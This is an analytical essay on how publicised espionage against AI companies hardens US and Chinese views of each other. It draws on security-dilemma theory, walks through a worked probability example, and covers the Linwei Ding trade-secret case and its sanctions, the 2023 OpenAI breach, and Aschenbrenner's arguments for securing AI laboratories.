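# How exposed spying on AI companies hardens US and Chinese views of each other

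## Why a discovered spy can look like proof of hostile intent

Espionage against AI companies is the secret gathering of what they know, through employees, hacking or other means, for a foreign government or a rival firm. In the 2020s it became part of a public quarrel between the United States and China, whose governments both see AI as a source of economic and military power. American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing the company's AI secrets, and American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models. Chinese authorities accused American intelligence services of hacking Chinese networks.

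Most spying never comes to light. When an operation, or an allegation of one, does become public, the accusing government often treats it as evidence of what the rival wants. Sanctions, bans, export controls or tighter secrecy may follow, and officials may still see the rival as hostile long after the case has closed. Hardening means this lasting shift, as it appears in official language, law and policy. Whether a discovered spy is good evidence of hostility depends mostly on whether a rival with no hostile plans would have spied in the same position. Scholars of international politics were debating that problem long before AI companies became targets.

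### What the companies hold

An AI company's model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it and has the machines to run it can use and adapt the model without doing any research of their own.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, discusses methods, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as how to clean the training data, arrange the network, or tune a model after its main training. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. A stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights yield one model, which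 will become outdated. But the thief also needs chips, data and engineers to use a method, so the same document may be worth a great deal to a large laboratory and very little to a small one.

Methods are also harder to guard. A training recipe may exist in code, in an internal memo and in the memories of the people who wrote it, and some of the field's most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which such knowledge can leave a company, and the experts they consulted rated the human routes as highly feasible even for weak attackers. An outsider can sometimes infer a method from how a finished model behaves. Distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, copies some of the stronger model's abilities without access to the company's files.

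Spies might also want the designs of AI chips and of the data centres that join thousands of them into one machine. The files that Ding took covered these designs. Other targets include a company's schedule for its next model, its orders for computing power and its unpublished test results, which would show a foreign government how far ahead the company is. A government would want to know that whether it was frightened or predatory.

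### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the best-known statement of the problem of reading a rival's intentions. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each must protect itself, and many ways of doing so make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but a navy built to keep shipping lanes open, as Britain's was, can also raid coasts and cut off colonies. Other states have to plan for what the ships can do, whatever they were built for, so they arm too, and the first state then sees its neighbours arming.

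Much then depends on whether leaders understand their own part in this. Jervis describes leaders who know that their arms are defensive and assume that the other side knows it too. They therefore see no honest reason for the other side to complain, and so "objection proves that the other is aggressive". His example is the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation which felt targeted should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary. By this logic, any Soviet objection to the treaty would be a sign of guilt. The same reasoning extends easily to spying, because an official who is certain that their own country threatens no one will struggle to see why a peaceful rival would need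 to spy on it.

Jervis accepted that suspicion is sometimes warranted. In the 1930s, British leaders believed Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views on the origins of the First World War. Their policy, which would have suited an insecure Germany, "helped destroy Europe".

Jervis had already contrasted these two errors in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In its deterrence model, the rival really is aggressive and sees concessions as weakness, so firmness keeps the peace. In its spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for threats, so firmness makes matters worse. Poast (2021), in a thread about the book titled *To understand international politics, you need to "think about thinking"*, stresses how much the models' predictions differ, since preparing for war steadies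 relations in the deterrence model but can cause war in the spiral model.

In *Three Types of Spirals*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera complains that Jervis never specified what a spiral consists of, and that research on the subject suffered as a result. Van Evera notes that people commonly use the term for any conflict that feeds on itself, and that different kinds of spirals have different causes and cures. A run of accusations and sanctions between Washington and Beijing over AI espionage may well feed on itself, but that alone does not show whether it started from fear or from a real conflict of aims.

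To choose between the models, a government needs diagnostic evidence, which is much more likely to turn up if the rival is hostile than if it is defensive. Jervis observes that governments look for acts that a satisfied state would have no reason to take. A new railway near a frontier, for example, is more alarming if no trade will use it. In January 1939, when Mussolini said that Hitler's arms programme was defensive, Neville Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what the additional arms were for. But Jervis warns that such inferences easily go wrong, because states underestimate how much they threaten others. The theft of AI secrets is also poor evidence of hostility, because nearly all of them have commercial value. A thief might be after money, safety or a military lead, and would take much the same files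 in each case.

### Intrusions made for defence

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) applies the security dilemma to hacking. It argues that to damage a particular system, attackers usually have to get inside it well in advance, study it and build tools to suit it. A government that only wants the option of striking in a future war therefore has to break in during peacetime. Governments also break in for defence, since the surest way to learn what foreign hackers are planning is to look inside their machines. Any intrusion into an important network threatens its owner, because the access used to read files could later be used to erase them.

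Buchanan's main example concerns the US National Security Agency (NSA), which in the 2000s was trying to protect American networks from a group of Chinese hackers it had code-named BYZANTINE CANDOR. The NSA hacked into the infrastructure the group used, and from there into five of the computers from which the group launched its operations. Buchanan says the agency found information that network defenders needed, including the source code of new hacking tools and details of future targets, such as biographies of senior White House officials. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), he wondered what the Chinese would have thought if they had discovered the operation. They would have found a foreign intelligence agency deep inside their computers, with nothing to show that its purpose was only defensive.

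A government that discovers an intrusion has to guess the intruder's intent. Buchanan expects its judgement to depend on how far it trusts the intruder, how critical the network is and how dangerous it considers intrusions in general. The government formed its views on the first and last of these before the intrusion, so the discovery is likely to confirm what it already believed.

Scholars disagree about how dangerous this is. In *Roundtable 10-6* by Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018), a set of reviews of Buchanan's book with his reply, the political scientist Jon Lindsay objects that the feared escalation has hardly ever happened. He notes that governments hit by disruptive attacks or large espionage campaigns did nothing, imposed economic sanctions or retaliated quietly. He adds that the American and Soviet services spied on each other aggressively throughout the Cold War, and that each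 side learned what the other cared about by doing so. Buchanan grants that no state had yet answered a cyber attack with a military strike, but he points to cases in which states misread intrusions. In 1998 top American officials feared that a series of intrusions into military networks, known as Solar Sunrise, was the prelude to a crippling attack by Saddam Hussein's hackers. The intruders were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old who had done it for fun.

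The record favours Lindsay on the question of war. But Lindsay counts sanctions as restraint, and between the United States and China they are one of the main signs that views have hardened. Two governments can avoid war and still come to treat each other as enemies in their technology laws.

### An invented example

A made-up example shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival state is hostile rather than merely defensive. The analyst's security service then catches the rival spying on an AI company. How much should that change the analyst's estimate?

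That depends on two probabilities: the chance of catching a hostile state at this, and the chance of catching a defensive one. Say that they are 0.95 and 0.90, because practically every capable state spies on its rivals. Now imagine 100 hostile rivals and 100 defensive ones. The service would catch 95 of the hostile states and 90 of the defensive ones, so of the 185 states caught, 95 would be hostile, or 51%. As a formula:

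(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

The discovery has moved the estimate by about one percentage point.

A second analyst agrees with all of this except the 0.90. This analyst thinks a defensive state has little reason to spy on a foreign AI company, and puts the chance of catching one doing so at 0.20. The service would then catch 95 hostile states and 20 defensive ones, so the probability that a state caught spying is hostile would be 95 out of 115, or about 83%. Both analysts started at 50% and heard the same news. They could study the spy's laptop together and still disagree, because their dispute is about what a non-hostile rival would do, which they can't learn from the laptop.

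Repetition widens the gap. If a second exposure follows, independent of the first, the suspicious analyst reaches 96%. The other analyst would need ten exposures to get to 63%. (Experiments on threat perception test whether people really revise their views like this; the arithmetic only shows what a consistent observer would do.)

There is a fair case that the higher number is closer to the truth for AI. "All nations spy, and all nations know this," Buchanan writes, and AI gives even a peaceful government unusually strong reasons to spy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing ways of measuring its abilities are imprecise. It also describes a widespread fear that the first country to build AI far beyond human intelligence could dominate all the others.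 A government that took this fear even half seriously would want to see inside its rival's laboratories. The 2025 US AI Action Plan tells various agencies to monitor foreign frontier AI projects, according to *IAPS Researchers React*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Monitoring need not involve theft, but it would be surprising if intelligence agencies relied on published papers alone. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence. If they are right, that is a separate reason to doubt the 50% starting point.

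The case for a low number depends on the kind of spying. In the roundtable, Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security, objects that Chinese industrial espionage has little to do with protecting Chinese networks and is meant for economic and sometimes military gain. A defensive state could find out how good a rival's model is without copying chip designs and passing them to its own companies. So 0.90 seems reasonable for spying to assess a rival, but probably too high for theft to supply a domestic industry. Even such theft may not show hostile intent, since a state might steal to get rich without planning to harm anyone's security, a possibility that a choice between "hostile" and "defensive" leaves out.

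The number of exposures is also a weak guide, because it depends on how hard a government looks. Suppose the security service in the example halves its effort, so that its chances of catching the two kinds of rival fall to 0.475 and 0.45. One exposure still moves the first analyst to 51%, but exposures come half as often. If the service instead increases its effort, it exposes more spying even though the rival's behavior hasn't changed, and an observer could mistake the rising count for rising aggression.

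A government that finds a spy must also choose whether to make the discovery public, and it may prefer to say nothing and keep watching. The NSA's operation against the Chinese hackers became public only because Edward Snowden leaked the documents. Private researchers now expose many operations that governments would have kept quiet, and Buchanan notes that the Cold War had no comparable industry. Slayton replies, in effect, that security firms have products to sell and that officials who warn of foreign hackers are often asking for money and authority. Buchanan answers that competing firms often reach the same findings and that many researchers, at universities and in civil society groups, have no profit motive. This is a good reason to believe that the operations happened, but a much weaker reason to think that the exposed ones are typical.

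### Four questions for every case

The first question about any exposed operation is what the spy took. Weights, methods, chip designs and plans have different uses, so a list of stolen files is usually the best clue to the operation's purpose that an outsider will get. Often the spy tried and took nothing, or nobody has shown what was taken.

A spy's tie to a state can also be unclear, because many cases fall between an intelligence officer under orders and an engineer hoping to start a company. Nina Kollars, another reviewer in the roundtable, stresses how hard it can be to tell whether a state directed an attack, encouraged it or simply benefited from it. Joseph Nye's introduction mentions Chinese hackers who worked for the army from nine to five and for themselves from five to nine. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation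 Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) blames six Chinese companies for copying American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". Saying that the government probably knew about the copying is a much weaker claim than saying that it directed the copying.

Whether exposed spying looks like proof of hostile intent depends partly on how each side describes it. A government can present the same theft as one employee's crime, a company's misconduct or a hostile state's policy, and only the last makes it evidence about the rival's intentions. Officials on the accusing side may also take the accused government's denial or counter-accusation as further proof, much as Acheson was ready to do with Soviet objections to NATO.

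It is hardest to establish whether an exposure caused the measures that followed it. Governments cite espionage to support policies they already wanted, so a sanction that follows an exposure may have other causes. The case against Ding, for example, may have affected American policy, but it did not prompt the first sweeping limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China. The United States imposed those in October 2022, seventeen months before prosecutors announced the charges.

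## The Google engineer Linwei Ding: from indictment to sanctions

In January 2026 Linwei Ding became the first person an American jury convicted of economic espionage over AI. That August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, but left his theft convictions in place. Since Ding's conduct was not in question, the case lets us check whether officials and the press described it differently after the ruling, and whether American policy changed too.

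### The copying and the start-ups

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where the company trains and runs its AI models. Prosecutors said he began stealing secrets three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

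Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* describes how Ding copied information from internal Google documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He did this from May 2022 until the spring of 2023.

Over the same months Ding was building a second career in China. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) gives the prosecutors' dates. In June 2022 the chief executive of the young company sent Ding several emails indicating that he would become its chief technology officer. From the end of October 2022 to late March 2023, while still employed by Google, he was in China meeting investors to raise money for the company. He owned a fifth of its stock. By early 2023 he was also setting up his own firm,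 Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, with himself as chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm with a start-up programme, gave Zhisuan seed money for a stake.

Most of the prosecutors' evidence that Ding approached the Chinese state dates from the autumn of 2023, months after his last upload. In September and October he sought work with organizations controlled by the Chinese government. Late in the year he applied to a "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of the government schemes that encourage skilled people to come to China, and wrote that he would help the country reach international standards in computing power.

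In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned from Google, Ding downloaded the files from the cloud account to his own laptop. Federal agents arrested him the following March, and a grand jury indicted him. A second indictment, in February 2025, sorted the stolen material into seven categories and charged him with two crimes for each, for a total of 14 counts.

### What the files described

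The seven categories covered the hardware and software used to train and run AI models, but not the weights of any model. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took documents on Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and on its systems built around graphics processors, the more common kind of AI chip. Other documents described the software through which the chips communicate, the software that manages thousands of them as one supercomputer, and a network card that Google designed to move data quickly between machines.

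Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutors said the documents would have let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. The defence replied that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that some of the information was already public in patents. The jury sided with the prosecutors, and the judge later upheld its finding on this point.

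Reports of the case give different totals for what Ding took. The largest, 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages, is the government's figure for everything he moved to the cloud account. Earlier coverage cited "more than 500 files", a count prosecutors gave before the trial. At the trial they asked the jury to treat only 105 documents as trade secrets, or about one in twelve. The Justice Department's figure of more than 2,000 pages "containing" trade secrets is probably the length of those 105 documents. That would make them about 19 pages each, compared with an average of 11 for everything he copied. The greater length seems plausible for detailed technical designs.

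The contents fit a commercial motive well. Google wanted some of these chips to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in renting out computing power, and to reduce its dependence on the chipmaker Nvidia. A start-up selling computing power in China could want the designs for the same reasons. The designs also had strategic value. *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, points out that American export controls have left Chinese AI firms short of advanced chips, and that systems of the kind Ding worked on could help them make up for the shortage.

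### Theft and economic espionage

American law has two crimes for stealing a trade secret. The ordinary one, theft of trade secrets under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, requires the thief to intend to benefit someone other than the owner economically. Each count carries up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Economic espionage, under section 1831, requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Each count carries up to 15 years and a $5 million fine.

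Ding's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft and that Ding had never disclosed the secrets to one. Vince Chhabria, the federal judge in San Francisco who heard the case, rejected both arguments in 2025. He wrote that although the word "espionage" appears in the title of the statutory section, nothing in its text requires a government to have taken part. The thief also does not have to hand anything over, and the intended benefit can be strategic, tactical or reputational rather than financial.

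A conviction for economic espionage depends on what the thief intended, so it is weak evidence of what the foreign government intended. An engineer who steals chip designs to build a computing centre for a Chinese city is guilty if a jury is sure he meant the city government to benefit, even if nobody in that government has heard of him. People who follow such cases through headlines could easily miss this distinction.

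Chhabria let the espionage charges go to trial mainly because an internal memo from Ding's company described marketing its services to public universities and municipal governments. At that early stage, this was enough to support a claim that Ding meant to serve government bodies. The judge was much less persuaded by the argument that Ding knew about China's AI policies and wanted to advance them. He called it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government rather than benefit himself through an opportunity the government was providing. Prosecutors would have to prove that Ding intended to benefit the government, not just China as a country.

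That distinction matters a great deal in an economy where the state sets industrial priorities and buys much of what it encourages. Without it, almost any engineer who took secrets to a Chinese AI start-up could count as an economic spy, because the start-up would be advancing a national goal and probably hoping for public customers. Prosecutors could fairly answer that Chinese industrial policy works by having the government announce what it wants and ambitious people pursue it. But responding to a government's incentive is different from working for that government, and the statute requires proof of what a particular defendant intended.

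Chhabria also said at a hearing in April 2025, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, that he was unlikely to dismiss the espionage charges but "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. Critics had made a similar complaint about the China Initiative, the Justice Department's campaign of 2018 to 2022 against Chinese economic espionage. The remark played no part in the ruling, but it shows that nine months before the trial the judge was wondering how much the case depended on Ding's link to China rather than his conduct.

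### The trial and the problem of dates

The trial lasted 11 days. Molly Priedeman, one of the prosecutors, told the jury that the dates of Ding's copying matched those of his business dealings, and that he uploaded more Google documents when investors in China asked for more technical detail. Grant Fondo, for the defence, said that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell any of the documents. He argued that the government was asking the jury to speculate that Ding had intended for months to do things he never did. The jury began deliberating on the afternoon of 28 January 2026 and convicted Ding on all 14 counts the next day.

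His lawyers asked Chhabria to overturn the verdict, which a judge can do if no reasonable jury could have found the crime proved beyond reasonable doubt. At two hearings, the first in May, Chhabria explained why he thought this might be such a case.

Chhabria's objection concerned the timing of the evidence. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023. The theft was espionage only if Ding, when he committed it, intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. But the evidence that he wanted to work with state-controlled bodies came from September and October 2023, about five months after the uploads had stopped. Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in the autumn.

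Casey Boome, another of the prosecutors, answered that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had planned as early as May 2022 to make his own company succeed by partnering with the Chinese state, and that he carried out the plan in the autumn of 2023. Later actions can be evidence of earlier intent, but the inference is weaker here because Google's chip designs would have been useful to Ding whoever his customers were. Zhisuan also did not exist in May 2022, and a month later Ding was discussing a job at a different company.

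The prosecutors could have used a later date, December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his laptop. He had already approached the state bodies by then, so the evidence of his intent came before the download. Priedeman argued that the uploads and downloads were different means of committing the same crime, with the same secrets and the same goal. Chhabria replied that Ding had completed the theft by April, and asked how a download eight months later could be the same crime. He also told the prosecutors that they had never presented the December downloads to the jury as theft. Fondo said the prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial with a few sentences.

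The problem with the dates came mostly from how the prosecutors had argued their case, but in his order of 20 August 2026 Chhabria also doubted that the evidence showed Ding working for Beijing at any point. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial had indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. Even for the last months of 2023, he wrote, the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government".

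Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven counts of economic espionage and upheld all seven counts of theft. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The defence lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) concluded in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can itself weaken the proof that he meant to help a foreign government.

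### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The sentence also included two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The seven theft counts alone could in theory have brought 70 years.

Both sides are appealing. The Justice Department is challenging the acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The government can appeal because the jury had already found Ding guilty, so a higher court could restore the verdict without a second trial. Ding is challenging his theft convictions, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. The appeals court may have to decide whether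 wanting to sell services to a government is the same as wanting to benefit it. In 2025 Chhabria thought the plan to serve public bodies was enough to let the charges go ahead, but after seeing the evidence in 2026, he thought it showed that Ding was looking for customers.

An acquittal does not prove that Ding had no wish to help Beijing, because courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Intelligence analysts can rarely wait for that much proof, and one could reasonably think it possible that Ding had the Chinese state in mind from the beginning. But the evidence for this is thin even by a looser standard. No witness or document at the trial connected his colleagues to the government, and he applied to the talent plan only after he had finished copying.

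A government could encourage theft without ordering it, by offering grants and contracts and not asking where a returning engineer's knowledge came from. This would leave no evidence for a court to find, and talent plans may well have that effect in some cases. But a government that simply wanted skilled engineers would run the same schemes and would attract some thieves along with the honest applicants. In the terms of the earlier invented example, a case like Ding's is about as likely under a hostile Chinese government as under a merely ambitious one, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether Beijing is hostile. This was also true in January, since the jury had not needed to find that China did anything.

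### How officials described the verdict

The Justice Department's announcement of 30 January described the case in stronger terms. Its opening sentence fairly summarised the verdict, saying that Ding had stolen the secrets for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. John Eisenberg, the department's head of national security, was also careful, saying that Ding had pursued ventures "aligned" with the Chinese government. But Roman Rozhavsky, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", which usually implies some kind of instruction or understanding. The jury had not found any such arrangement, and Chhabria had ruled the year before that the prosecutors did not have to prove one.

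On the day of the announcement, Rozhavsky also connected the case to what he called the increasingly severe threat from China and spoke of holding foreign adversaries accountable. This turned a verdict about one engineer's state of mind into evidence about a country, without any new facts.

The FDD brief, which appeared three days later, repeated the official claim that Ding had acted on behalf of the Chinese government and said that the case highlighted Beijing's continuing effort to steal American technology. It also said that Ding had "worked with" Chinese talent programmes, whereas the Justice Department had said only that he applied to one. It recommended more investigations of Chinese espionage, more money and staff for enforcing export controls, and closer checks by the agencies that fund research. The brief acknowledged that such prosecutions often fail because it is hard to prove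 that a defendant meant to benefit Beijing directly, the point on which Ding's prosecution failed in August.

Ding's conviction gave a vivid new example to people whose policy was already set. The belief that China steals American technology on a large scale does not depend on his case, and FDD would no doubt have wanted tighter export controls without it. As Adams and Brown recall, the Justice and Commerce Departments set up a joint force against the illegal export of sensitive technology in February 2023, a year before Ding's arrest.

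### Sanctions on five Chinese entities

The clearest measure to follow from the case came after the acquittal, on 19 October 2026, when the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on 5 January 2023. U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) requires the President to report to Congress at least once a year on thefts of American trade secrets. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023), a law firm's guide, explains that the President must then sanction any foreign person the reports identify as having knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft. The theft must seriously threaten American national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. The Act also covers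 those who gave significant support to such a theft.

So the law does not require that a foreign government was involved, or that the thief wanted to help one. The acquittal made no legal difference because Chhabria had left the theft convictions standing, and they were a sufficient basis for action.

The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, Ding's own company, after finding that it had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, a significant theft of trade secrets on or after 5 January 2023, the day the President signed the Act. Ding began uploading in May 2022, so the finding can rest only on the last months of uploads or on the December downloads. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the State Department listed MiraclePlus for supporting the theft by putting seed money into Zhisuan. It also listed two investment funds because MiraclePlus manages them,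 and a fifth company because one of those funds owns it.

In *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, blocks the funds' property and prohibits all transactions with them except imports of goods. The funds lose access to American banking and foreign exchange, and Americans may not buy significant amounts of their equity or debt. A separate licence gives people with existing dealings time to wind them down.

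These measures reach well beyond Ding's start-up. MiraclePlus invests in Chinese technology companies generally, and it set up its first fund in June 2020, almost two years before Ding copied anything. IANS reports that Ding advertised his experience with Google's internal systems when he applied to the MiraclePlus programme, so the firm had at least some reason to ask questions. But IANS reports no finding that MiraclePlus knew about the stolen documents, and no court has examined the firm's part. In 2024 Law360's *US intellectual property based sanctions could be imminent* noted that nobody yet knew how much proof of theft the State Department would want before using the Act, or whether it would wait for a court to find that a theft had occurred. The department had a jury's verdict against Ding, though one under appeal, but relied only on its own judgement in sanctioning his investors.

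The October sanctions would probably have come even if Chhabria had upheld every count, so they don't support the conclusion that Washington punished China harder as its case got weaker. The government could have used the Act at any time from 2023 but first did so in February 2026. The first targets were a Russian broker of stolen secrets and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), so officials were beginning to use a neglected law and were not using it on China alone. The October sanctions do show that losing the espionage convictions did not stop the government from imposing them.

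The connection between the exposure and the sanctions is also unusually direct here. The State Department said the sanctions followed the investigation of Ding by the Justice Department and the FBI, and all five targets had a link to his company. It is hard to see why US officials would have chosen them without the case.

### What changed after the acquittal

The State Department's account of the crime was narrower than the Justice Department's. According to Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), a digest of sanctions notices, the State Department's release said that a jury had convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets, and that he had stolen to benefit himself and technology companies based in China. IANS gives the same number of counts and the same beneficiaries. Neither source lists the Chinese government, which the Justice Department had named as a beneficiary in January.

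Neither summary mentions that the same jury had convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage, that a judge had acquitted him of those counts two months before the sanctions, or that the Justice Department was appealing. The State Department's reported statement about the conviction was true, and officials deserve some credit for not repeating a claim that had failed in court. But someone who remembered the January headlines would not have learned from this version that the espionage convictions had been overturned.

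The change of wording may reflect the two departments' different jobs rather than a change of mind in government. In January prosecutors were announcing an espionage conviction, so they naturally stressed China's government, while in October the State Department was applying a law about theft and needed only to describe a theft. The Justice Department's appeal is better evidence of what officials believed, and it suggests they still thought Ding was an economic spy.

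The State Department also described the stolen files in October as concerning "super intelligence", where the Justice Department had written about "artificial intelligence" in January. The theft sounds much more serious to readers who take the new term to mean machines far more capable than people. But the files were the same, and China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains "super intelligence" as another name for artificial intelligence. The State Department seems to have changed the wording without making a new claim about what Ding took.

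Some press coverage was out of date. Reuters reported the acquittal on the day of the ruling, and an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in October covered the January verdict, the judge's decision and the appeal. But China Money Network, relaying a report from the Chinese-language service of Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, still introduced Ding as an engineer convicted of economic espionage. Readers of that report would have taken the sanctions as punishment for spying. A few articles cannot establish what the public believed, but the outdated version of the case was still circulating in both Chinese and English two months after the ruling.

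The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's reply of 20 October, *商务部新闻发言人就美以窃取商业秘密为由制裁中国企业答记者问* (2026), mentions neither Ding nor the American judge in his case, though Beijing might have been expected to use the acquittal. The judge had found that the evidence did not connect Ding's theft to the Chinese government, and had wondered aloud whether prosecutors would have brought the case against someone dealing with another country. In the reply, a spokesperson accused the United States of stigmatising Chinese companies by playing up "so-called" theft of trade secrets, and called the sanctions egregious. The spokesperson said China's progress in AI came from long investment in research and had nothing to do with theft.

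The ministry could have given a stronger answer by citing the acquittal. Instead, it put quotation marks around the theft, the part of the case that had held up in court. Citing the acquittal would have meant accepting that an American court could judge the matter fairly, and the same court had convicted Ding of stealing. It would also have kept attention on one engineer when the ministry wanted to talk about the treatment of Chinese companies in general. Whatever the reason, an American official who already distrusted Beijing could read the reply as a refusal to admit even a proven theft, while a Chinese official who already distrusted Washington could read the sanctions as an attack on China's AI industry, using a minor crime as a pretext.

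*China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the English report from the state news agency Xinhua, encouraged the second reading by combining the reply with the ministry's protest against a new ban on Chinese AI in American federal agencies. The ministry threatened "necessary measures" if the United States did not reverse the sanctions, but did not name any. According to Xinhua, it also urged Washington to make good use of the two governments' dialogue on AI, so it still left room to talk.

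## Hacking attempts on AI companies and AI policy experts

Ding's case gave American officials a name, a list of files and a start-up with investors to sanction, which is more than hacking usually gives them. Between 2023 and 2026, hackers broke into OpenAI's internal messages, tried to trick people at AI organisations into opening malicious files, and wrote to policy experts under false names. The US government said little publicly about most of these incidents.

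### The breach OpenAI kept quiet

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. According to Verdict, the hacker stole conversations from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest advances, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April. The public learned of the breach in July 2024, when two people familiar with it described it to the New York Times.

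Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) reports that OpenAI executives kept the breach quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. So they saw no threat to national security and did not tell the FBI, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* recounts.

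They may have been right about the hacker, but they have not published their evidence and did not ask the agency best placed to check it. Their test for disclosure also suited the theft of customer data better than the theft of research. A stolen conversation about a training method harms no customer, but it could be worth more to a rival laboratory than a customer list.

Nobody accused China of the breach, so Beijing had no need to respond. The breach did embarrass OpenAI, and Fortune (2024) reported it alongside another lapse from the same week, when an engineer pointed out that ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations unencrypted. OpenAI had already appointed Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board in June, partly to help protect it from cyberattacks, according to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*. The appointment came before the breach was publicized,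 but the breach itself may have influenced it.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, was much more worried. While there, he had sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI said it disagreed with his account of its security and had dealt with the 2023 breach before he joined. In June 2024, a month before the breach became public, he made his case at length in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*.

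Aschenbrenner thought AI as capable as human experts was plausible by 2027, and expected what followed to decide the military balance between the United States and China. On that timetable, companies with the security of ordinary start-ups were already developing the most important methods. If China stole them, the United States would lose the lead that gave it time to slow down and make a dangerous system safe. He wanted the companies to vet their staff more strictly, isolate their data centres and move sensitive research into secured rooms. He thought they would eventually need the government's help, because no private company could keep out a determined state by itself.

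The 2023 breach supports one step of this argument, because if a lone outsider could get into OpenAI's internal discussions, an intelligence service probably could too. The breach doesn't show that China had tried, but Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't require that, or even that China be hostile, since a theft would erase the American lead whatever the motive. So one can accept his security advice and still doubt that a captured spy reveals much about Beijing's aims.

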